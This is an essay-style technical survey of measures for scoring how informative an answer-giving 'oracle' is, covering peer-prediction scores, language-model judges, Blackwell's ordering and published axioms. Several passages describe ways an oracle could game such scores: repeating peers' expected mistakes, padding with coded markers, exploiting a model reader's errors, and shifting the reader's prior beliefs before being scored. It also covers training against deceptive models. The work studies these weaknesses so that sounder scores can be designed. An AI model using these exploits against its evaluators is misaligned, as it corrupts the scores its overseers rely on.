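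Lu and colleagues tested GPPM on about 198,000 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants and on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020. The average score fell when they replaced a review with a review of a different restaurant or paper, and when they deleted every other sentence or every other judgment.

Lu and colleagues also replaced human reviews of papers with reviews by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Under GPPM, the score fell by an average of 10.0 for GPT-3.5 and 2.9 for GPT-4. With the abstract included, the falls were 9.2 and 5.4. The differences varied widely between individual pairs of reviews. If they follow a normal distribution, the GPT-4 review would still score higher than the human one about 44% of the time without the abstract and 36% with it. Lu and colleagues assumed that the human reviews were the best, but the peer reviews were also by humans,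 so some of the advantage may come from people tending to raise the same points.

Their comparison was with a score based on numerical ratings, not with a language model acting as judge. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, made that comparison. They subtracted the log-probability of the peer's review before the model reads the candidate's:

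GEM = log p(B|A) − log p(B)

GEM-S = log p(B|A,θ) − log p(B|θ),

where θ is the synopsis. The subtraction turns the average into an estimate of mutual information. GPT-4o put the reviews into a standard format, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 supplied the probabilities.

In one test, an instructor had graded about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals. The rank correlation with those grades was 0.43 for GEM, 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.54 for GPT-4o acting as judge, so GPT-4o did slightly better on ordinary reviews.

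Xu and colleagues then altered human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR in 2023. The table gives the resulting change in each average score, in standard deviations. The score should fall after the first three alterations, which make a review less informative, and should not rise after the last three, which leave the content unchanged.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
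|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete them and let GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Substitute a review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Rephrase with Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The judge was more sensitive to missing sentences, but it preferred a fluent review by a model that had seen only the abstract. GEM-S penalised that review three times as heavily as GEM did, which is the expected effect of conditioning on the abstract. The resistance to padding is weaker evidence because the added sentences were the same in every review, and rewriting everything in a standard format may have removed most of them before scoring.

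Xu and colleagues used the scores to compare reviews by language models with reviews by people, and the ranking depended on the synopsis. Several large models beat the human average under GEM and under GEM-S with the abstract as synopsis. When the synopsis also listed the strengths and weaknesses that the paper's authors had stated, people scored highest. Xu and colleagues suggest that models repeat what authors say about their own work, while human reviewers don't bother to. The formula can't be used to decide whether such points belong in a review, because that depends on what reviews are for.

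The estimates also depend on the model that supplies the probabilities. Xu and colleagues prove that a more informative candidate scores at least as high as a less informative one, up to an error that depends on how closely the model's probabilities match the real ones. Nobody can measure that match for free text. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter Llama with the 70-billion version hardly changed the ranking of reviewers, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.93, but these are two sizes of the same model and may share the same errors.

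### Asking whether two answers have the same source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, avoid log-probabilities. They show a language model two responses and ask whether both came from the same source, such as one news article. Half the test is on real pairs and half on shuffled pairs, and the score is

share of real pairs recognised + share of shuffled pairs rejected − 1.

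A model that recognises 90% of real pairs and rejects 80% of shuffled ones gives a score of 0.7. This score is a lower bound on TVD-MI, a different kind of mutual information that measures the total variation distance between real and shuffled pairs. TVD-MI obeys the data-processing inequality but can't exceed 1.

They chose it because large amounts of ordinary mutual information are very hard to establish from examples. Suppose a scorer has 1,000 pairs of responses and makes no assumptions about how responses are distributed. By Robertson and Koyejo's theorem, allowing a 5% chance of failure on top of the estimator's own, no method can guarantee more than

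log₂(2 × 20 × 1,000²) ≈ 25 bits,

even if the responses share hundreds. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 180 trillion pairs. For TVD-MI the corresponding ceiling is so close to 1 that it hardly matters. This is a worst case, and ordinary texts may be much easier to handle.

The experiments covered two translation tasks, seven summarisation tasks and peer review of ICLR papers. For each task, about 30 agents, each with different instructions, wrote responses. Some tried to do the job well, while others distorted the content or made little effort. GPT-4o-mini was both the reader that matched responses and a judge that picked the better of two.

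TVD-MI gave the good-faith agents higher average scores in all ten tasks, by 1.8 to 7.2 standard deviations. Without the source document, the judge scored them higher by at least half a standard deviation in only four tasks, and in three it scored the bad responses higher. With the source, it reached that threshold in nine tasks and did better than TVD-MI in two. When Robertson and Koyejo repeated two of the tasks on smaller samples with Llama 3.3 70B, the judge with the source did better in both, with gaps of 4.7 and 9.7 standard deviations against TVD-MI's 1.9 and 6.7. TVD-MI's advantage over the judge is therefore clearest when the judge can't consult the source, which is also when there is no oracle to check answers against.

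They also disguised summaries of Reddit posts in four ways. The table shows how often a pair of faithful summaries outscored a pair with one faithful and one bad summary, where 0.50 is chance:

| Change to the text | TVD-MI | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch letters between upper and lower case | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Replace formatting with short coded tags | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
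| Pad with a row of X's | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Insert coded markers at regular intervals | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

TVD-MI, at 0.77 before the changes, held up well, but its scores rose under all four changes, by 0.03 to 0.11. Two scores based on log-probabilities rose more on average, and the coded markers raised GPPM by 0.97. These increases may not matter to a builder who only wants to rank finished texts, but an oracle trained on such a score would learn to add whatever raises it.

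TVD-MI also has a simple degenerate optimum, because it doesn't condition on the question. If every response is just the title of its source, the reader can match all the real pairs and reject all the shuffled ones, so the score reaches its maximum of 1. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that agents could add shared but unhelpful detail to increase the overlap. Their proof doesn't cover this case, and their experiments didn't test it.

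### Training on agreement

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction both to train a model and to compare finished answers. Several models answer the same question, and a separate language model, the expert, scores each answer by how much it raises the log-probability of the others. The 37,079 questions covered 85 fields, from mathematics to law. All had known answers, which Qiu and colleagues used only to check the results.

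They first made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To repair it, they collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of them told to deceive, and trained the damaged model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on a judge's ratings recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

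In further tests, the expert had to distinguish honest from deceptive copies of the same model. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked well at a size ratio of over 100. A small model that can't tell whether a proof is right may still recognize that two proofs are similar.

The training result is encouraging but limited. The score was used to choose between answers that the four copies had already written, which is weak optimisation. Three of the four copies were not trying to deceive, so a true answer usually appeared alongside other honest answers. The theory covers a single participant who lies while the others are honest, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion to future research.

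Their main theorem also assumes that all participants and experts start with the same probabilities, which they call unrealistic. A second theorem instead requires a large and varied pool, whose size grows with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. A four-option question needs about 720 participants and as many experts, while free text of up to 1,023 characters needs about 800,000 of each. These figures hold if the builder accepts a 5% chance of failure and if the limit on how much answers can be related and beliefs can differ is ten times the gain from lying that the builder will tolerate. The training experiment had four participants and one expert, so the theorem does not guarantee its success.

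### When the peers are wrong

Mutual information between answers measures how well they predict each other, and shared mistakes raise it as much as shared knowledge does. Suppose both engineers stop inspecting bridges and instead follow the same manual, which is right 90% of the time. Each is as accurate as before, but they now always agree, so the mutual information between their answers rises from 0.32 bits to 1 bit.

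Against such a peer, an oracle that always knew the true cause and reported it honestly would match the manual 90% of the time and score 0.53 bits, while one that predicted and repeated the manual's mistakes would score the full 1 bit. Qiu and colleagues point out that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. They count this in favour of the method, since a well-informed answer helps the expert predict less informed ones. But an oracle with the same ability can also earn the points by giving the wrong answer it expects from its peers.

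Language models that learned from similar text are likely to share errors, as engineers might if they all used the same manual. Xu and colleagues warn that if all the peer reviews came from GPT-4o, their method might unfairly rank GPT-4o first. They therefore require peer answers that contain original information from humans.

People share mistakes too. Most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because the city is large and famous. In 2017, Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed also asking people how they expect others to answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than expected. If 60% say yes but the average prediction was 75%, the chosen answer is "no", because 40% gave it and only 25% were expected to. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others don't, so they predict many "yes" answers, which helps keep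 the expected share of "no" below the actual share.

Other people's or models' answers can stand in for the truth only if some of the people or models giving them know the answer. When an oracle tells the truth, its answer shares at most as much information with a peer's answer as the peer has about the target. If the peer identifies the cause of a collapse 60% of the time, a perfect answer scores 0.03 bits on average. If the peer is guessing, a perfect answer scores zero. So if only the oracle can answer a question, the true answer scores the same as no answer.

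## Which formal properties would a sound measure of answer quality need?

Each score so far gives the wrong value to some output. A copy of the question wins under information distance, a believable falsehood ties under entropy reduction, and a perfect answer earns nothing when no peer knows the truth. The failures suggest eight properties that a sound measure should have:

1. Copying earns nothing. An output that only repeats the question scores 0, whatever the target is.
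2. Honesty pays. If the oracle gives the target probabilities p, then no answer has a higher expected score, calculated with p, than one that leaves the reader believing p. This rules out "Box 3" from an oracle that knows the coin is in box 6.
3. Irrelevance doesn't pay. Text that tells the reader nothing more about the target earns nothing and costs something for its length. This rules out the record of coin flips, alone or attached to an answer.
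4. The reader matters. The score depends on what a stated reader can extract from the output, so recoding can change it. This rules out the letter that stands for box 6 in a private code.
5. Computation counts. If the reader can't work out a result but understands it once told, the result earns credit. This rules out a tie between "83" and a blank page when the question asks for the smaller prime factor of 8,051.
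6. Garbling never helps. If somebody turns one answer into another by a process that doesn't consult the target, the average score doesn't rise. This rules out a blurred or noisy version that outscores the original.
7. Influence earns nothing. The oracle can't gain by changing the target or the reader. This rules out the forecast that ruins a bank in order to come true.
8. The maximum is useful. Among all possible outputs, every one that gets the highest score is a good answer. This rules out useless winners that nobody thought to list.

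Honesty here concerns the beliefs an answer produces, which can differ from what the answer says. Suppose an election has two candidates, and the asker moves every probability the oracle states halfway to 50%. An oracle that is 70% sure of the first candidate then maximizes its expected logarithmic gain by claiming 90%, because the asker ends up at 70%. The gain rewards honest wording only if the asker takes stated probabilities at face value.

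The ban on influence also has to cover the beliefs the reader starts with. Suppose the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 50%, and the oracle lowers this to 1% in an unscored conversation. If the oracle's next answer raises it to 93%, the oracle earns log₂ 93 ≈ 6.54 bits instead of the 0.90 it would have earned starting from 50%. The builder therefore has to record the starting probabilities before the oracle says anything.

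### The scores compared

The first table applies the scores to the six outputs of the eight-box example, in bits unless noted. Where a score depends on the asker, the table uses the one who assigns 93% probability to a named box. The rows marked "average" describe an oracle that always gives that kind of answer and picks its false boxes at random. The readers in the usable-information row take box names literally but can learn how far to trust them. The peer in the next row is right 93% of the time and has correctly named box 6. The last row applies a penalty of 0.01 bits per word or coin flip.

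| Score | "Box 6" | "One of boxes 5 to 8" | "Box 3" | Question repeated | Coin flips | Private letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the question | Low | Low | Low | Highest | Low | Low |
| Surprisal | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1,000 | 3 |
| Belief change, over everything | 2.44 | 0.76 | 2.44 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Entropy reduction | 2.44 | 0.76 | 2.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information with the target (average) | 3 | 1 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
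| Usable information (average) | 3 | 1 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain in predicting a peer's answer | 2.79 | 0.88 | −2.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Epiplexity | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Logarithmic gain | 2.90 | 0.94 | −3.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic gain with a length cost | 2.88 | 0.88 | −3.66 | −0.05 | −10 | −0.01 |

The logarithmic gain and the gain in predicting a peer rank the two useful answers highest and score the other four at zero or below. Rewards based on the likelihood of a reference text behave like the logarithmic gain when the reference is the true answer. Usable information also ranks the six answers correctly, but only because these false answers are random. If the oracle chose its false boxes by a rule simple enough for the readers to learn, the false answers would score 3 bits.

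The second table shows which of the first six properties each score has. For scores that depend on a reader, we assume the reader has limited computing power and already has the question.

| Score | Copying earns nothing | Honesty pays | Irrelevance earns nothing | Reader matters | Computation counts | Garbling never helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information distance | No | No | No | No | No | No |
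| Belief change, over everything | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Entropy reduction | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mutual information with the target | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Usable information | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gain in predicting a peer (GEM-S) | Yes | If peers are honest and informed | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Epiplexity | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
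| Logarithmic gain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

No score in the table prevents influence by itself. Preventing it requires a step such as erasing some answers before anyone reads them. No formula guarantees that the highest-scoring answer is useful, since even the logarithmic gain rewards a string of punctuation that exploits a model reader's errors. No score has a "Yes" in both of the last two columns, and this pattern is not specific to these scores but follows from the theory of garbling.

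### Blackwell's ordering

In 1951 and 1953 the statistician David Blackwell published a way to compare experiments, by which he meant anything that produces observations whose probabilities depend on an unknown fact. An oracle that answers a question is therefore an experiment. One experiment is sufficient for another if someone who has only the first one's result can use it, adding randomness if needed, to generate a result with the same probabilities as the second one's, whatever the unknown fact is. Statisticians call this step garbling.

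If an oracle always names the true box, but its answers are passed on unchanged only 93% of the time and otherwise replaced with one of the other seven boxes at random, the result is the oracle that is right 93% of the time. This garbling reduces the mutual information from 3 bits to 2.44.

By Blackwell's theorem, one experiment is sufficient for another exactly when it is at least as valuable in every decision problem about the unknown fact. One direction is easy to see, because anyone with the better result can garble it and then follow whatever plan they would have used with the worse one, so they never need to do worse. The converse is surprising, because it means that an experiment that is never worse for any decision can always be garbled to reproduce the other.

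Van Rooy states a simpler version for questions whose answers don't overlap and contain no errors. Learning the exact box is at least as useful for every decision as learning which half it is in, because each box lies wholly inside one half. Learning the half and learning whether the box's number is even can't be ranked this way, because neither set of answers subdivides the other.

Mutual information ranks any two oracles, while Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose one oracle reports which half of the row holds the coin, and another reports only whether the coin is in box 1. The reports carry 1 bit and 0.54 bits. The asker can then take a bet that wins 5 if the coin is in box 1 and loses 1 otherwise. With no report, the bet has an expected value of −0.25, so the asker declines. With the report about the half, the asker takes the bet only when the coin is in the same half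 as box 1, which gives an expected gain of 0.25. The report about box 1 raises the expected gain to 0.625, although it carries fewer bits. For a bet on which half holds the coin, the report about the half is more valuable.

According to *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017), both the amount of information and how much of it is relevant to the decision at hand matter. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) describes Blackwell's theorem as in some sense stronger than the data-processing inequality. Blackwell's ordering can't compare every pair of experiments, which is inconvenient in practice, so *Weighted Garbling* (2024) proposes a more permissive ordering that can compare more of them. For experiments with finitely many outcomes, a simple linear program can measure how far such a comparison departs from Blackwell's.

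### Published axioms

Statisticians and economists have already written down requirements for measures of information. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, asks for three things:

- The measure of an experiment is a real number.
- It is zero for an experiment whose observations have the same probabilities whatever the unknown fact is.
- If one experiment is sufficient for another, its measure is at least as high.

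Ginebra justifies the zero by the principle that nobody should pay to avoid seeing a result. He argues that only a "silly information measure" would break the last requirement, since anyone with the better experiment could simulate the worse one.

The axioms are deliberately weak. Any increasing function of a valid measure is also valid if it maps zero to zero, so the axioms don't fix a unit such as bits. Ginebra considers also requiring that the measures of independent experiments add up, but rejects this. Repeating an experiment that completely settles the question adds no information. For example, two oracles that always name the true box provide 3 bits together, the same as one.

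These axioms also apply to the whole pattern of an oracle's answers, so an oracle that lies by a fixed, reversible rule gets the same measure as an honest one. They leave out the resources an experiment uses, which for an oracle would include the length of its answers.

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, come closer to scoring one answer at a time. They measure a piece of news by the asker's beliefs before and after it, and call a measure valid if it equals the value of the news in some decision problem. They prove that a measure is valid if and only if news that leaves beliefs unchanged scores zero, news never scores below zero, and the expected total score of two pieces of news that arrive one after the other doesn't depend on their order.

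The condition about order excludes some natural-looking measures, including every ordinary distance between sets of probabilities. Suppose a yes-or-no fact has a probability of 50%, and the score is the change in that probability. An oracle that states the answer at once scores 0.5, and a hint afterwards adds nothing. If it first gives a hint that moves the probability to 75% or 25%, it scores 0.25. The full answer then moves the probability by 0.25 three times in four and by 0.75 one time in four, for an average of 0.375. The total is 0.625, so the oracle scores higher by giving the hint first.

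Squaring each change removes the incentive to delay. The immediate answer earns 0.25, and the hint and answer together earn 0.0625 + 0.1875 = 0.25. Frankel and Kamenica prove that, in the settings they study, valid measures are the only payment schemes that never reward delay. Kullback–Leibler divergence is also valid, but entropy reduction isn't, because it can be negative.

Validity doesn't protect the asker from lies, because none of the three conditions refers to the true answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the logarithmic gain that the asker expects from an answer, calculated using the beliefs that the answer has just produced. An asker who believes "Box 3" therefore expects it to have helped a lot, whether or not it is true. The result about delay also assumes that the asker has the right probabilities for the news it receives, which isn't the case when an oracle lies on purpose.

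Xu and colleagues prove that a message unrelated to the target provides no usable information. They deliberately give up the data-processing inequality, under which processing a message cannot add information about the target. They consider it right for studying the limits of a communication channel but less appropriate for machine learning, where a program that turns raw pixels into useful features makes an image's label easier to predict.

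None of these systems addresses influence. All of them treat the unknown fact as something that an observation reveals and can't change.

### Why garbling and computation conflict

Let S(A) be the average score of an oracle's answers A. Suppose that copying the question Q earns nothing and that garbling never helps:

S(Q) = 0, and S(T(A)) ≤ S(A) for every rule T that doesn't consult the target.

Now let the oracle compute its answer from the question alone, so that A = T(Q). Then

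S(A) = S(T(Q)) ≤ S(Q) = 0.

"83" is such an answer to the question about 8,051, so it scores at most zero. The same is true of the proof of any theorem and the solution to any puzzle, however hard they are to find. A score that gives these answers credit while keeping the copy at zero cannot satisfy the data-processing inequality.

Letting the copy score above zero doesn't help, because the inequality by itself gives S(T(Q)) ≤ S(Q). The copy therefore scores at least as high as every answer computed from the question, which makes it a degenerate optimum for a mathematical question.

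The argument also applies outside mathematics. Let K be everything the asker already has, such as a thousand pages of inspection records on a bridge. If repeating the question and those records to the asker earns no credit, neither does any conclusion drawn from them, even one that would take a team of engineers a year to reach. Ginebra's axioms lead to the same result for an asker who has the records, because an experiment that only repeats them has the same outcome whatever the unknown facts turn out to be.

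The rule against garbling also conflicts with the requirement that a score depend on the reader. The proof that a reversible recoding T leaves mutual information unchanged uses only the data-processing inequality, so any score S that garbling can't raise satisfies S(T(A)) = S(A). *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* notes that two experiments that differ only by a permutation of their outputs are each at least as good as the other in Blackwell's ordering. The private table that renames the eight boxes is such a permutation, so a measure that ranks plain answers above coded ones must violate that ordering.

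### What a length cost removes

A length penalty also violates the rule that garbling an answer, meaning processing it without consulting the target, can't raise its score. If the answer is "Box 6" followed by 1,000 coin flips, deleting the flips doesn't require consulting the target, yet it raises the score under any length penalty. A builder can avoid this conflict by applying the rule only to the measure of what the reader learns and subtracting the length penalty afterwards.

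If the gains are measured exactly, a tiny per-word penalty is enough to remove junk, because junk adds zero bits. A 20-word detail that raises the probability of the true cause from 90% to 95% adds 0.078 bits, so it still raises the score under any penalty below about 0.0039 bits per word.

A model reader's errors make the per-word penalty harder to choose. Suppose 20 words of confident-sounding filler raise the model's probability for the true cause enough to gain 0.2 bits. Any penalty large enough to remove the filler, which means more than 0.01 bits per word, also removes the genuine detail.

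Some useful parts of an answer add nothing to its score, even when the score is measured exactly. If the reader fully believes "83", adding "because 83 × 97 = 8,051" doesn't change the reader's probabilities, so any penalty on length removes the explanation. Yet the explanation lets a person check the answer without trusting the oracle. The same penalty removes the warning from "Box 6, but the lid is sharp", because the target is only the coin's location.

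The builder can protect reasons and warnings by changing the reader or the target. A more sceptical reader gains from a reason it can check, and a warning counts if the target includes injuries. Both changes require the builder to know in advance which details the asker will want.

### A weaker rule for limited readers

A weaker version of the rule against garbling can hold for a limited reader. Let V be the set of permitted readers, as in the definition of usable information, and suppose that any permitted reader may apply the rule T before reading and still be permitted. Then, for target X,

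I_V(T(A)→X) ≤ I_V(A→X).

The proof is that a permitted reader of A can match the best permitted reader of T(A) by applying T first. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) likewise treats the data-processing inequality as a fact about minimisation that can be stated without probabilities, and shows that it also holds for suitable restricted sets of decision rules.

Processing that the reader could have done unaided never raises the score. If every permitted reader can delete every second sentence or swap synonyms themselves, neither step can increase usable information. Decrypting a message or factoring a 600-digit number may increase it, because the reader can't do those things. This removes the conflict with computation, since the answer "83" can receive credit when the reader couldn't easily have found it.

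Whether the weaker rule holds depends on how the builder limits the reader. It holds when the reader and T must both run in time polynomial in the input's length, because running one after the other still takes polynomial time. It can fail when the reader has a fixed budget of 1,000 steps, because a reader that needs all 1,000 to process T(A) has none left to compute T(A) from A. If T takes 10 steps, the safe comparison is between a 1,000-step reader of T(A) and a 1,010-step reader of A.

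A single frozen reader usually lacks this guarantee. It interprets every text in one fixed way and can't translate it first, so translating a coded answer into plain English can raise the score. Deleting a falsehood can also raise the score. For example, replacing "Box 3" with silence rightly raises the logarithmic gain from −3.64 bits to 0.

Readers who take answers at face value can be worse off for hearing more of the truth. Van Rooy reports a theorem by the economist John Geanakoplos about such readers. For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be in box 1, 2 or 3. The oracle says "1 or 2" when the coin is in box 1, and "2 or 3" otherwise, so every answer is true. The reader can take a bet that wins 3 if the coin is in box 2 and loses 2 if it isn't.

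With no answer, the chance of winning is one in three, so the asker rightly declines. After either answer, the asker thinks the chance is one in two, expects to win 0.5, and accepts. The asker thus always bets and loses one-third on average. A vaguer answer, "1, 2 or 3", would have prevented this loss. Yet the logarithmic gain is always +0.58 bits, because the probability the asker assigns to the true box rises from one-third to one-half.

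Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes an asker who knows how the oracle picks its answers. Such an asker would infer from "1 or 2" that the coin is in box 1 and decline the bet. So a positive gain in bits shows that the asker's beliefs have moved towards the truth, but not that a naive asker will make better decisions.

### Making the highest score useful

For the logarithmic gain, a condition on the reader can guarantee a useful maximum. Let r(x\*|a) be the probability that the scoring reader gives the truth x\* after output a, and let s(x\*|a) be the asker's. Suppose that for every possible output

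log₂ r(x\*|a) ≤ log₂ s(x\*|a) + ε.

Under this condition, no output gives the scoring reader over ε bits more information about the truth than it gives the asker. If "Box 6" raises the reader's probability on the truth to 93%, the oracle's highest-scoring output must raise it to at least 93%. The asker then assigns the truth a probability of at least 0.93 × 2^−ε, which is about 87% when ε is 0.1 bits.

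The condition is needed only to rule out a scoring reader that understands, or seems to understand, something the asker can't. A reader that misses things the asker would understand does no harm beyond lowering the standard the oracle has to reach.

The bound ε has to hold for every output. The string of punctuation that gives a model reader 99.9% confidence in box 6 leaves the asker at 12.5%, so ε must be at least 3 bits. The guarantee then falls to about 12%, which is less than the 12.5% the asker started with. Comparing the model reader with real askers on thousands of normal answers wouldn't reveal anything about such strings. Searching for them would give some evidence, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

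### Has the hard part only moved?

All of this assumes that someone has already specified the target, the reader and often the importance of different facts. A critic can fairly object that these inputs contain most of what makes an answer good, and that the formula only computes a score from them.

Frankel and Kamenica's theorem supports the objection. Every valid measure corresponds to a decision problem, so a builder who chooses a measure also chooses which decisions matter, intentionally or not. For a yes-or-no fact, they show that each valid measure is a weighted collection of simple decisions, in which the asker acts if the probability is above some cutoff r. Measuring in bits gives a cutoff the weight 1/(r(1 − r)), so a decision with a 99% cutoff counts about 25 times as much as one with a 50% cutoff. The squared change in probability weights all cutoffs equally.

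Choosing the target requires at least as much care. Suppose someone asks which of two roads to a bridge is quicker, and the oracle knows that the bridge fell this morning. If the target is the quicker road, "the north road" scores the full bit, while "the bridge has fallen" scores zero even though it is the more useful answer.

Warstadt and Agha's experiment on helpfulness contains milder examples. A burglar asks whether anyone is in a house and is told, "If there are two cars in the driveway, then someone is home." Participants rated the helpfulness of this answer 0.89 out of 1, although it raised the probability of "yes" only from 30% to 44%, a gain of 0.55 bits if someone is home. The answer tells the burglar where to look next. Another person asks whether an exchange student is from Madrid. Participants rated the answer "She's either from Madrid or Moscow" 0.70, although it raised the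 probability of "yes" only from 34% to 50%. Warstadt and Agha suggest that this answer may have made people surer of their estimate without changing it much. A score whose target contains only "yes" and "no" doesn't measure either kind of help.

But these parts may be easier to specify than quality itself. A measure of quality must give a sensible value to every string an oracle could return, whereas a target only has to describe what the asker wants to know. If the builder picks a slightly wrong target, the oracle answers a slightly different question, and the asker can often notice this and ask again. A slightly wrong measure of quality, however, may give its highest value to an output that nobody foresaw.

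The builder doesn't need to know what matters to the asker when the oracle can settle the target completely, because by Blackwell's theorem no other report is more useful for any decision. If the oracle knows the coin is in box 6 and the asker will believe it, it can say "Box 6" without knowing whether the asker wants to open the box, avoid it or bet on it. Payoffs matter when the oracle can give only part of the answer, as when it must choose between reporting which half of the boxes holds the coin and reporting whether the coin is in box 1.

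Specifying the reader also makes the score easier to measure. Xu and colleagues prove limits on the error in estimating usable information from examples, and the limits are tighter for simpler sets of readers. For readers that make linear predictions from data of bounded size, quadrupling the number of examples halves the limit. Builders can also test a reader separately by checking whether it draws the same conclusions from an answer as the people it represents.

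I find the reply convincing for questions with a short, agreed list of possible answers, such as which box holds a coin or which share will rise most.

It is weaker for a question like why a bridge fell down. One list of causes might contain "a bad weld" and another "a bad weld that inspectors missed because they had too little time". Whoever writes the list decides how deep the explanation should go, which is much of what the asker needed the oracle to judge.
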